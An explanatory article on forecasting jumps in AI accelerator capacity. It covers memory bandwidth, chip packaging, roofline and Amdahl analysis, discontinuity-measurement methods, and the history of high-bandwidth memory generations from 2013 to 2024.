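# Can forecasters anticipate jumps in AI computing capacity from new chip packaging and memory?

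## How memory and packaging limit what an AI chip can do

An AI accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Companies train and run AI models on large numbers of these chips, so most forecasts of AI progress assume some rate of improvement in accelerators. For a long time it was natural to assume a smooth trend, because chips improved mainly as manufacturers made transistors smaller.

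Part of the recent improvement in AI chips has come from changes other than better transistors. Manufacturers now stack memory in layers next to the processor and join several pieces of silicon into one unit. These techniques arrive in steps, and a single product generation can more than double a number on a specification sheet. A forecaster who extrapolates from transistors alone might miss such a jump. Whether the capacity to train or run AI models also jumps depends on which part of the chip was limiting it.

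### Inside the package

A product sold as a "chip" is a package that holds one or more dies and their memory on a shared base. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. In Nvidia's H100, from 2022, the logic die, which does the arithmetic, has an area of 814 square millimetres, according to *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025). That is nearly as large as a die can get, because chipmaking machines print a field of only 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. A designer who wants more logic has to join several dies, or chiplets, in one package.

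Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the logic die. Each stack consists of layered dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, connected by vertical wires. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, list five stacks for the H100's generation, with 1,024 data pins each. The H100's memory bandwidth, meaning the bytes per second that can move between memory and processor, is 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s). That is about 5.2 gigabits per second for each of the roughly five thousand pins, which is slower than the pins of a fast DDR5 module, the standard memory of servers. HBM gets its high bandwidth from its large number of wires. A DDR5 module delivers about 51 gigabytes per second, so matching one H100 would take about 65 modules.

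An ordinary circuit board can't hold all the wiring needed between the logic die and the HBM stacks, so manufacturers set them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate).

In side-by-side packaging, every link to memory has to cross the edge of the logic die, which has much less room for connections than its face. Long, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Upright DRAM on Logic* that memory beside a single full-sized die therefore gains bandwidth mainly through faster links. 3D stacking avoids this limit by placing dies on top of one another, so the connections can spread over the whole face of the die.

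Stacking memory and logic makes it harder to remove heat and deliver power. Heat from the logic has to escape through every DRAM die if the memory is on top. Putting the logic on top instead means that its power and signals have to pass through the memory. In one scenario that Long and colleagues modelled, HBM on top of a hot logic die hit its temperature limit at 3.1 TB/s, while HBM beside the die reached 14.9 TB/s. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic more slowly, which reduces performance only slightly in work that needs few calculations per byte.

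The logic die also has its own memory, SRAM, which is much faster than HBM but takes up far more area per byte. The H100's largest on-chip cache holds 50 megabytes. A language model with 70 billion weights (the numbers it learned in training) fills 70 gigabytes at one byte per weight, about 1,400 times as much. So the weights stay in HBM, and the logic die must fetch them again for each pass through the model. A few companies avoid this by spreading a model over the SRAM of many chips.

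### Prefill, decode and the key-value cache

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model runs in two phases. During prefill, the system processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it writes the remaining tokens one at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Reprocessing the entire conversation at every step would be very wasteful. Instead the system stores two sets of intermediate results for each earlier token, the "keys" and "values" that the model's attention mechanism uses to look back over the text. This store is the key-value cache, and its size is easy to work out:

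cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. For every token in the context, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, this key-value cache takes up about a third of a megabyte per token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the total at 1.3 gigabytes for a context of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for 128,000. The chip has to read the whole cache each time it generates a new token.

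Prefill and decode differ in how often the chip reuses a weight after fetching it. In prefill, the chip uses each fetched weight for every token in the prompt, and there may be thousands. In decode for a single user, it uses each fetched weight for only one multiplication and one addition. *FengHuang* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, for the model Qwen3, decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

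### The roofline rule

Engineers turn this into numbers with the roofline rule:

attainable rate = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, and "operations per byte" is the number of calculations the program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. The rule assumes the chip can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how fast the program runs.

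The H100's peak "dense" rate is about 990 trillion operations per second (990 TFLOP/s) in FP16, a 16-bit number format. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that rate, which the chip can reach only on matrices with a particular pattern of zeros. Dividing the dense rate by the chip's memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second gives about 295 operations per byte. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), from a supercomputing course, calls this ratio "machine balance". Work is memory-bound if it does fewer operations per byte than this and compute-bound if it does more.

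Training is comfortably compute-bound. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, shows that for the large matrix multiplications that dominate training, with 16-bit numbers, operations per byte roughly equal the number of tokens in each chip's batch. About 300 tokens are enough to balance arithmetic and memory reads on an H100. A training batch of 512 texts of 4,096 tokens each, split over 128 chips, gives each chip about 16,000, so good software can do most memory reads while the arithmetic runs. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* shows that this stops working when the matrices are split into small enough pieces, because the arithmetic shrinks faster than the reads until the reads limit the speed.

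Single-user decode sits at the other extreme. Take a 70-billion-parameter model (a parameter is a weight) at one byte per weight, on one H100. Each new token requires a read of all 70 gigabytes, so the ceiling is

3.35 TB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 48 tokens per second

or about 21 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic for that token, two operations per weight, takes 0.14 milliseconds at peak rate. The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. A chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same memory would have the same ceiling of 48, and one with twice the bandwidth would have a ceiling of 96. Nor does real hardware sustain its full rated bandwidth. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes 75% of it, which brings the 48 down to 36.

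Real workloads are less clear-cut, because each phase mixes many operations with different ratios. Zhang and colleagues simulated an H100 running BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, and found that removing 40% of the memory bandwidth made prefill only 17% slower, while removing half the compute made decode for 64 simultaneous users only 22% slower. Each phase therefore still depends partly on both resources, and the balance shifts as models change. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Fewer tokens then share each weight, and Li and colleagues find that this pushes prefill towards being memory-bound too.

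According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), chips' peak computing rates doubled every 2.3 years, while their memory bandwidth doubled about every 4 years. At those rates, the number of operations a chip must perform on each byte it reads from memory to reach its peak computing rate doubles roughly every five years.

### Batching

The usual way to ease the memory limit in decode is to serve many users together. With a batch of N users, the chip fetches each weight once and applies it to N tokens, which gives 2N operations for each one-byte weight. On the H100, with 16-bit arithmetic, the computation takes as long as reading the weights at about 148 users. Up to that point, adding a user barely increases the time spent on the weights. Erdil shows that beyond it, a larger batch slows every user down without making tokens cheaper.

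Reaching 148 is hard because an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the weights in this example take up 70. At 1.3 gigabytes of cache per user, the rest has room for only seven people with 4,000-token conversations, even if the software needs no working space. Those seven would get at most 42 tokens per second each, or nearly 300 in total, which is about six times the single-user figure but still far from using the arithmetic units fully. The capacity of the memory therefore matters as well as its speed, and operators get more of it by splitting the model over several accelerators.

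The caches are a harder problem, because all users share the weights but each conversation needs its own cache. Long and colleagues note that the number of operations per byte of cache stays fixed however large the batch grows. Measurements support this. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found that the attention step, where the chip reads the caches, saturates memory at large batch sizes. *SLIM* (2026) recorded memory-bandwidth use near 80% on average during large-batch decode of Mistral-7B, with peaks close to 100%, while the arithmetic units ran well below their limit. Long conversations therefore work against batching, which otherwise brings decode closer to a balance between arithmetic and memory use.

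### Effective capacity

A chip's specification sheet lists its peak rates. To predict what AI companies can do, forecasters need measures closer to useful output, with different ones for training and inference (running a finished model).

**Effective training capacity** is the number of useful operations per second that a system performs in training. It equals the peak rate times the share of that rate actually used, which Epoch AI says is typically 20% to 70%. For one H100, that is about 200 to 690 TFLOP/s. If a new chip doubles the peak rate but the share used falls from 50% to 40%, effective capacity rises by a factor of 1.6.

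**Effective inference capacity** is the number of tokens per second that a system delivers when it runs a given model at a stated speed per user. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) modelled 128 accelerators running Llama 3 70B with a short context. The system could give a single user about 2,100 tokens per second. The same system could produce 822,000 tokens per second, almost 400 times as many, when it served as many users as its memory could hold, but each user then received only 42. A claim that a chip is "ten times faster at inference" therefore means very little without a stated speed per user.

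### From specification to workload

Suppose a share f of a workload's running time is memory-bound, and a new chip multiplies memory bandwidth by b while leaving everything else alone. The memory-bound part shrinks from f to f/b, and the remaining 1 − f takes as long as before. So

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/b)

Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the speed-up from faster memory. If memory bandwidth limits 60% of the running time (f = 0.6) and bandwidth rises to 2.4 times its old level (b = 2.4), the new running time is 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 of the old one. The speed-up is about 1.54, so a 140% increase in bandwidth on the specification sheet makes the workload run about 54% faster.

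| Memory-bound share of time | 1.5× bandwidth | 2.4× bandwidth | 10× bandwidth | Unlimited bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 60% | 1.25 | 1.54 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.43 | 2.11 | 5.26 | 10 |

If anything, the formula overestimates the speedup, because an operation now limited by memory may reach the chip's arithmetic limit before it gets b times faster.

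The formula does reasonably well against a real case. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured single-user decode of a 7-billion-parameter model on the L4, a small Nvidia card with 300 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, and on the H100, which has 11 times as much. Time per token was 62.3 milliseconds on the L4 and 14.8 on the H100, a factor of 4.2. Memory traffic at full rated speed would account for 81% of the L4's time, and with f = 0.81 the formula predicts a factor of 3.8. Part of the remaining time on the H100 was delay while the host processor launched thousands of small GPU programs. Launching them as one recorded sequence cut the time per token to 11.8 milliseconds, still about three times what the memory alone would need. Chen used plain PyTorch, a general-purpose software library, and a well-tuned commercial service would probably lose less time.

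Large systems also lose time because their chips have to exchange results many times per token. Davies and colleagues found that four times the bandwidth gave each user about three times the speed, and that further increases helped less and less. Erdil derived that when the operator can add as many chips as helps, the highest speed a single user can get grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling that speed takes eight times the bandwidth. The fuller version of the model gives a top speed for Llama 3 70B of 132 tokens per second on Nvidia's A100 and 152 on its successor, the H100, a gain of 15% from a generation that raised bandwidth by more than half.

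The formula describes how much faster a fixed piece of work runs. An exception that matters for anticipating jumps is that effective inference capacity at a fixed speed per user can rise by more than the bandwidth does. The chip reads the same weights in each step however many users it serves, so all the added bandwidth can go to reading more users' caches. For the 70-gigabyte model, if memory has room for every cache, the H100's bandwidth leaves time to read the caches of 10 users in each step at 40 tokens per second per user. With 2.4 times the bandwidth, it could read 97. At 10 tokens per second per user, the same upgrade raises the number of users by a factor of only 2.8.

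The 40-token case is extreme because it is so close to the old chip's ceiling of 48. Long and colleagues found a milder form of the effect when they modelled a proposed stacked-memory processor and a conventional one with a third of the bandwidth. At 83 tokens per second per user, the new design's total output was 2.0 to 3.4 times the conventional one's, depending on the model and on how much delay the host computer added to each step.

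## How to measure whether progress jumped

New accelerators regularly have twice the memory bandwidth of the previous generation, so a large ratio between two products doesn't show that anything unusual happened. A forecaster has to compare the new chip with what the earlier trend predicted for the same date, and the result depends heavily on how the forecaster draws that trend. Nvidia's 2026 flagship is six years ahead of the trend by one reasonable method and less than one year ahead by another.

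### Years of progress at the earlier rate

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how a research group interested in sudden advances in AI measured jumps in the history of other technologies. The researchers chose a metric, such as the height of the tallest building, and collected its record values. For each new record, they calculated the average rate of progress over an earlier period, usually treating that progress as linear or exponential, and worked out how long the same gain would have taken at that rate. Then they subtracted the time that had passed. In the group's example, a metric has grown by two units a year and stands at 600, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years.

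Chips improve roughly exponentially, and for an exponential trend the calculation is

jump in years = doubling time × log₂(new value ÷ old value) − years elapsed

Because of the subtraction, a catch-up after a long pause doesn't count as a jump. If bandwidth normally doubles every four years, stays flat for four years and then doubles all at once, the jump is zero. This makes the measure convenient for accelerators, whose specifications don't change between product launches.

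AI Impacts recorded jumps of ten years or more and called those of a hundred years or more "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new record was a real departure from it. When progress sped up for good, the researchers began measuring jumps against the faster trend after two surprising records in a row.

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) looked at 37 trends and found ten events that produced large, robust jumps and five more that produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the trend was too unclear for that to mean much. Nuclear weapons were one of the ten large jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as strong as TNT per unit of weight to twice as strong, and the first nuclear bombs were about 4,500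 times as strong as TNT.

The trends without jumps are more closely related to computing. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists no jump of ten years in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and none in the total capacity of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018. The cables are a fairly good parallel to new chip packaging, because engineers replaced copper with optical fibre during that period and the overall trend continued.

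The size of some jumps depends heavily on the curve used to project past progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But Grace used the Royal Navy's largest ships as a stand-in for the missing general record, and their growth was closer to a hyperbola. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

Grace also argues that an observer could have predicted one of the largest jumps. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, raised the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic by about 500 years' worth of progress. An unpowered missile can only fly that far if it starts at around 7,000 knots, far faster than any plane at the time. Rockets had been improving faster than planes, but they weren't in the transatlantic record because they couldn't yet cross the ocean. Anyone who followed rocket speeds could have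 worked out that the record would jump once rockets could cross. A packaging method that improves for years before it is cheap enough to sell could cause a similar jump in the record of accelerators, and a forecaster would have to follow the method in the laboratory to anticipate it.

### How often jumps happen

Of the 38 trends on AI Impacts' summary page, 12 (32%) contain at least one large, robust jump. The researchers had looked for trends that might contain jumps, so they describe the result as a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are.

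Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. After reading briefly about each, Sempere judged that 19 had seen a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps looked "big", which is 24% of the 50 technologies. Sempere guessed that about a third of those twelve would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, and so put the chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump at roughly 10%. For a technology that does have one, Sempere estimated the chance in any given year at about 1%.

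One reader, a member of the AI Impacts team, pointed out that the list mixed broad fields such as robotics with narrow products such as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it will probably contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Sempere checked this and found big jumps in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones, although the broad ones had more medium-sized jumps. Another reader thought the distinction between jumps and smooth progress was nearly useless, because anyone who searches the archives long enough can find some number that rose smoothly. This reader preferred to ask whether a change came too fast for the people it affected to react. Sempere replied that the judgements came from quick reading, not from that kind of search, which would only make the count of jumps too low anyway.

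In the exchange most relevant to hardware, some readers discussed whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was a jump, since it had ten times as many parameters as the largest model before it. One replied that OpenAI had spent more to follow a known pattern, and that forecasters should distinguish jumps in spending from jumps in technology. The two are also easy to confuse with chips, because a manufacturer can raise a package's bandwidth by using better memory or by buying more of it.

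The same reader calculated that a secret trillion-dollar AI project, ten thousand times as expensive as the projects of the day, would have been slightly less than four years ahead of trend, because the computing power behind the largest models was already growing so fast. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is therefore too high for accelerators, where a lead of two or three years would already matter a great deal to anyone forecasting AI. If flagship bandwidth doubles every 2.2 years, a new chip that appears two years after the last one would need more than forty times its bandwidth to be ten years ahead.

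### A forecast band

A smaller threshold creates a new problem, because ordinary irregularity can easily put a chip a year or two off the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a way to decide how much irregularity to expect. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm, μ is the average change per year, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The model works equally well for a quantity that rises, such as bandwidth. A forecaster using a line fitted through all the data expects the technology to return to that line after an unusually good year. In this random walk, the gain is permanent, and the next forecast starts from the new level.

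The forecast for τ years ahead is today's value plus τ times the average yearly change. If the forecaster estimates that average from the last m yearly changes, the typical error is

standard error ≈ K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from new shocks, which add up year after year. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope μ, which repeats in every year of the forecast. Because K is also an estimate, Farmer and Lafond multiply the squared error by (m−1)/(m−3) when m is small. A new product counts as a jump only if it is more than, say, two standard errors from the forecast.

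Farmer and Lafond tested the model on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and DRAM. They made more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates, each up to 20 years ahead and using only earlier data, and compared them with the actual costs. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, apparently because good years tend to follow good years. A version of the model that includes this correlation matched the errors well. Some of the 53 series contain abrupt changes of trend, which also affected the measured errors, so the band already allows for a normal amount of such change.

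Forecasters can also predict progress from an industry's total production instead of from time. Under Wright's law, for example, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two approaches and found that their errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases, so a result that is surprising under one method is usually surprising under the other.

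To draw a band for memory bandwidth, a forecaster needs a value for K, which measures how erratically a technology improves. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate. DRAM costs fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.45 a year, so the formula gives a K of 0.36, compared with a measured value of 0.38. For bandwidth that doubles every four years, the rate is 0.17 and K is about 0.15. With 13 years of past data, the two-standard-error band extends a factor of 1.4 above and below the forecast after one year, a factor of 2 after four years and a factor of 3.5 after ten.

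### Rubin against several baselines

Nvidia's Rubin GPU, its flagship for 2026, is a good test. Nvidia lists the GPU's memory bandwidth as 19.2 TB/s. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported that the company had recently lowered this figure.

Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that memory bandwidth doubles about every four years. At that rate, bandwidth would rise from the H100's 3.35 TB/s in 2022 to 6.7 TB/s in 2026. Rubin has 5.7 times the H100's bandwidth, an increase that would take about ten years at the same rate. It took four, so Rubin is about six years ahead of the trend.

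The other baseline uses only Nvidia's flagship chips. Memory bandwidth rose from 0.9 TB/s in the V100 of 2017 to 8 TB/s in the B200 of 2024, doubling every 2.2 years. At that rate, a 2026 flagship would have about 15 TB/s. Rubin is ten months ahead of that trend.

Epoch AI's figure is an average over 47 accelerators, including consumer graphics cards that use cheaper memory than HBM. It measures how quickly the typical machine-learning chip improved between 2010 and 2023, and the best chips improved faster. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap within one company's products. Across 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, bandwidth doubled every 3.41 years. Counting only each year's top performer, it doubled every 2.68 years.

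The measured lead also depends on the starting point. The H100 had the highest bandwidth of all 47 chips in Epoch AI's data and was already well above the fitted line. The six-year figure therefore applies the average chip's growth rate to the best chip's bandwidth. Starting from the line would put Rubin even further ahead, but part of that lead would come from the H100's earlier jump above the line. If the line had stood at half the H100's bandwidth in 2022, for example, Rubin would be ten years ahead, and four of those years would come from the H100's jump.

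| Baseline | Doubling time (years) | Forecast for 2026 (TB/s) | Rubin's lead (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's 47 accelerators, from the H100 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| All Nvidia data-centre GPUs, from the H100 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Nvidia's top GPU of each year, from the H100 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 2.8 |
| V100 to H100, from the H100 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| V100 to B200, from the B200 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 0.8 |

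The forecaster in the last row has an advantage over the others because they already know about the B200 and have to look only two years ahead. Someone extrapolating from Nvidia's flagships in 2022 would have used the V100-to-H100 trend and expected 9.6 TB/s. For forecasts made four years ahead, a lead of about two and a half years is probably the fairest estimate.

Even among flagship chips, the measured growth rate depends on the years chosen. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of remote computing for self-driving cars, estimates that bandwidth grew about 31% a year from the A100 in 2020 to the B300 in 2025. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports a roughly fourfold rise from the A100 to the B200, which works out to 41% a year if the period ends in 2024. The B300 had the same bandwidth as the B200, so the extra year without growth explains nearly all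 of the difference.

Whether Rubin counts as a jump under Farmer and Lafond's method depends on which trend their band is drawn around. Around Epoch AI's trend, the band's upper limit in 2026 is about 13 TB/s, or 16 TB/s if good years tend to follow good years, and Rubin is above both. Around the V100-to-H100 trend, the band runs from about 3 to 31 TB/s, and Rubin is well inside it. But this second band is based on only five years of data, and a chip would have needed nine times the H100's bandwidth to exceed it. Nvidia could plausibly have built almost nothing that would have counted as a jump, so Rubin's place inside the band is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted it.

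### Which number to compare

All of these figures concern a specification. A forecaster can also look for a jump in measured throughput, in throughput per dollar or per watt, in the speed each user gets, or in the capacity of the whole installed fleet. An event can be a jump in one of these measures but not in another. For example, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. AI Impacts calculates a jump of more than 2,000 years for a 140-character message, but Grace notes that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

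The trends also grow at very different rates. On an exponential trend, a result at twice the expected value is one doubling time ahead. At the growth rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's top chips, that lead is 2.7 years for bandwidth, 3.9 years for bandwidth per watt and nearly 13 years for bandwidth per dollar, which has barely grown because the chips became so much more expensive. Ma and Patterson even found that each unit of bandwidth in an HBM stack cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023. The total bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 grows 4.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, so a result at twice the expected total is only six months ahead. A lead in years therefore means little unless the forecaster also gives the metric and the factor.

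Rubin shows how far the levels can diverge within a single generation. Its specification sheet lists 2.4 times the bandwidth of Blackwell, the previous generation. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) compared the performance of 72-GPU racks from both generations running DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. They took the Rubin results from an early rack at the cloud company CoreWeave and the Blackwell results from their own measurements in July 2026.

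At speeds of up to 100 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the newer version of Blackwell. At 200 tokens per second the ratio was about four, and at 300 it was 5.4, because Blackwell could barely run that fast. At 350 Blackwell couldn't serve the model at all, so there is no ratio to calculate. As with the missile, a smooth improvement in hardware can look like a jump to someone who needs one particular speed.

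Rubin's lead is smaller when measured per dollar. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU costs its owner $3.57 an hour, against $1.84 for the older version of Blackwell. Tokens from that older version cost about 1.5 times as much as Rubin's at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and three times as much at 200 to 250.

Software improvements complicate any measured comparison. CoreWeave advertised a tenfold lead per megawatt over Blackwell at 150 tokens per second, but its Blackwell figures dated from 2025, and engineers had since made the same hardware much faster. A forecaster who compares each chip's results at launch leaves the old chip's later software gains out of the trend, which makes the new chip look like a bigger step. Comparing both chips on the same day puts the new one at a disadvantage because its software is less mature.

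Measured results also don't go back very far. Del Sozzo and colleagues used peak specifications because no single benchmark or AI model covers all the GPUs released since 2007. A forecaster can therefore fit a long trend to specifications, but for measured throughput usually has only comparisons between two or three generations.

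## How high-bandwidth memory developed from 2013 to 2024

Of the new packaging methods, stacked memory has the longest record. Manufacturers released five generations of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) between 2013 and 2024, enough to check whether each one broke the bandwidth trend or continued it.

### Many slow wires

Before HBM, GPUs used GDDR5, a graphics memory sold as separate chips that sit around the processor on the circuit board. A board has room for only a few hundred data wires, so designers ran each wire very fast. In mid-2014 Nvidia's top consumer card, the GeForce GTX Titan Black, moved 7 gigabits per second (Gb/s) over each of 384 pins, or 336 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in total. HBM takes the opposite approach, with far more pins at a much lower speed:

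bandwidth per stack = data pins × rate per pin ÷ 8

A first-generation stack had 1,024 data pins running at 1 Gb/s each, which gives 128 GB/s after dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes. Three such stacks could provide more memory bandwidth than the Titan Black, with pins one-seventh as fast.

Short, slow wires also save energy. In a talk titled *Highlights of the High-Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Standard*, Nvidia researcher O'Connor (2014) estimated that HBM uses 6 to 7 picojoules per bit, compared with 18 to 22 for GDDR5. A designer with a fixed power budget for memory could therefore move about three times as much data with HBM.

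A package gains bandwidth from faster pins, more pins per stack or more stacks. Adding layers to a stack increases its capacity but not its bandwidth. Each stack had 1,024 pins until HBM4 in 2026, and room for more stacks is scarce. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that HBM can use only two edges of the logic die because the chip's other connections need the rest. So most of the bandwidth growth in this period came from faster pins.

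### The generations, checked against the standards

All the columns below except the last come from Ma and Patterson's table of high-bandwidth memory generations. The last column gives the highest rate in the standards of JEDEC, the industry body that defines memory interfaces.

| Generation | Year | Gb/s per pin | GB/s per stack | Largest stack (GB) | JEDEC's top rate (Gb/s) and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
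| HBM | 2013 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 | 1.0 or 2.0, October 2013 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 | 2.0, January 2016; 2.4, December 2018 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 3.6 | 461 | 24 | 3.2, January 2020 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 6.4 | 819 | 24 | 6.4, January 2022 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 48 | – |

For HBM3, the rate and bandwidth match JEDEC (2022) exactly, although the standard also allows for future stacks of up to 64 GB. The date in the HBM2 row doesn't match the bandwidth. JEDEC's original HBM2 standard allowed at most 256 GB/s per stack. JEDEC (2018) raised that limit to 307 GB/s almost three years later and increased the maximum capacity to 24 GB. The row's combination of 2.4 Gb/s and 8 GB fits Samsung's Aquabolt product better than it fits either version of the standard.

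Bandwidth per stack doubles every 4.2 years from 2016 up to HBM3 if the starting value is 307 GB/s, or every 3.6 years if it is 256 GB/s.

The names ending in E come from the memory makers. JEDEC kept the name HBM2 for the faster version, and the 3.6 Gb/s expected from the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix exceeded the standard's limit, according to Smith (2020) in *JEDEC Updates HBM2 Memory Standard To 3.2 Gbps*. For the first generation, O'Connor gives a range of 1 to 2 Gb/s, while Shilov (2016), in *JEDEC Publishes HBM2 Specification as Samsung Begins Mass Production of Chips*, gives a maximum of 1 Gb/s. The first-generation stacks that SK Hynix sold ran at 1 Gb/s and held 1 GB each.

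### The P100 in 2016

The largest step came when Nvidia's data-centre GPUs switched from GDDR5 to HBM2. According to Smith (2016), in *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator*, the K40 and the later M40 both had 288 GB/s, and the P100 had 720. Nvidia advertised this as three times the bandwidth, but the ratio is 2.5. The K40 came out in late 2013 and the P100 in April 2016, about two and a half years later. With Epoch AI's four-year doubling time,

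jump = 4 × log₂(720 ÷ 288) − 2.5 ≈ 2.8 years

The jump shrinks to 1.0 year at the faster rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's top GPU each year. Ma and Patterson report that the bandwidth of Nvidia's GPUs rose 17-fold from 2012 to 2022, which implies a doubling every 2.4 years and a jump of about eight months.

All three baselines include chips from after 2016, so the P100 helped set the trends it is compared with. A forecaster at the time would have had data only on earlier chips, whose bandwidth had nearly stopped improving. Nvidia's best consumer card had 288 GB/s in early 2013, and its GDDR5 cards had reached only 336 GB/s by early 2016. A forecaster extrapolating from those three years would have expected bandwidth to double every 13 or 14 years, which puts the P100 about 15 years ahead of trend. That would pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but three years of data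 is far too little to establish a trend.

The result also depends on whether the forecaster counts by card or by GPU, and whether consumer cards are included. Nvidia had already sold the K80, a card with two GPUs and 480 GB/s between them, so the gain per card was only 1.5-fold, or less than a year ahead at Epoch AI's rate. AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, a consumer card from 2015, already used first-generation HBM to reach 512 GB/s, so in a record of all GPUs the transition happened in two smaller steps.

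Farmer and Lafond's error band gives a similar result. With the same settings as for Rubin, a forecast from the K40 centres on about 440 GB/s in 2016, with an upper limit near 780 GB/s. The P100's bandwidth is just below that limit.

*SummitDev Pascal Tuning* (2018), a set of slides from OLCF, the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge, gives peak 32-bit arithmetic as 4.3 TFLOP/s for the K40 and 10.6 TFLOP/s for the P100. This increase almost exactly matched the rise in bandwidth, and most of it came from smaller transistors and a larger chip. With the best GDDR5 then available, the P100 would have needed more than twice as many operations per byte to reach its peak arithmetic rate as it did with HBM. In the presentation *Pascal GPU with NVLink*, Nvidia engineers Danskin and Foley described HBM's bandwidth as keeping pace with the GPU's performance.

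For training neural networks, the M40 is the more relevant predecessor because it already had a peak 32-bit rate of 6.8 TFLOP/s. A compute-bound training job in 32-bit arithmetic could gain at most a factor of 1.6 from the P100, while software that could use 16-bit numbers could gain at most a factor of 3.1. The extra factor of two came from a change in the arithmetic units, not in the memory.

### From the V100 to the H200

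Later HBM chips fit the trend much more closely. The next table measures each step using Epoch AI's doubling time of 4 years and Del Sozzo and colleagues' doubling time of 2.68 years for top GPUs.

| Step | Years apart | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Lead at 4-year doubling (years) | Lead at 2.68-year doubling (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K40 to P100 | 2.5 | 0.29 to 0.72 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| P100 to V100 | 1 | 0.72 to 0.90 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
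| V100 to A100 | 3 | 0.90 to 1.9 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| A100 to H100 | 2 | 1.9 to 3.35 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| H100 to H200 | 2 | 3.35 to 4.8 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

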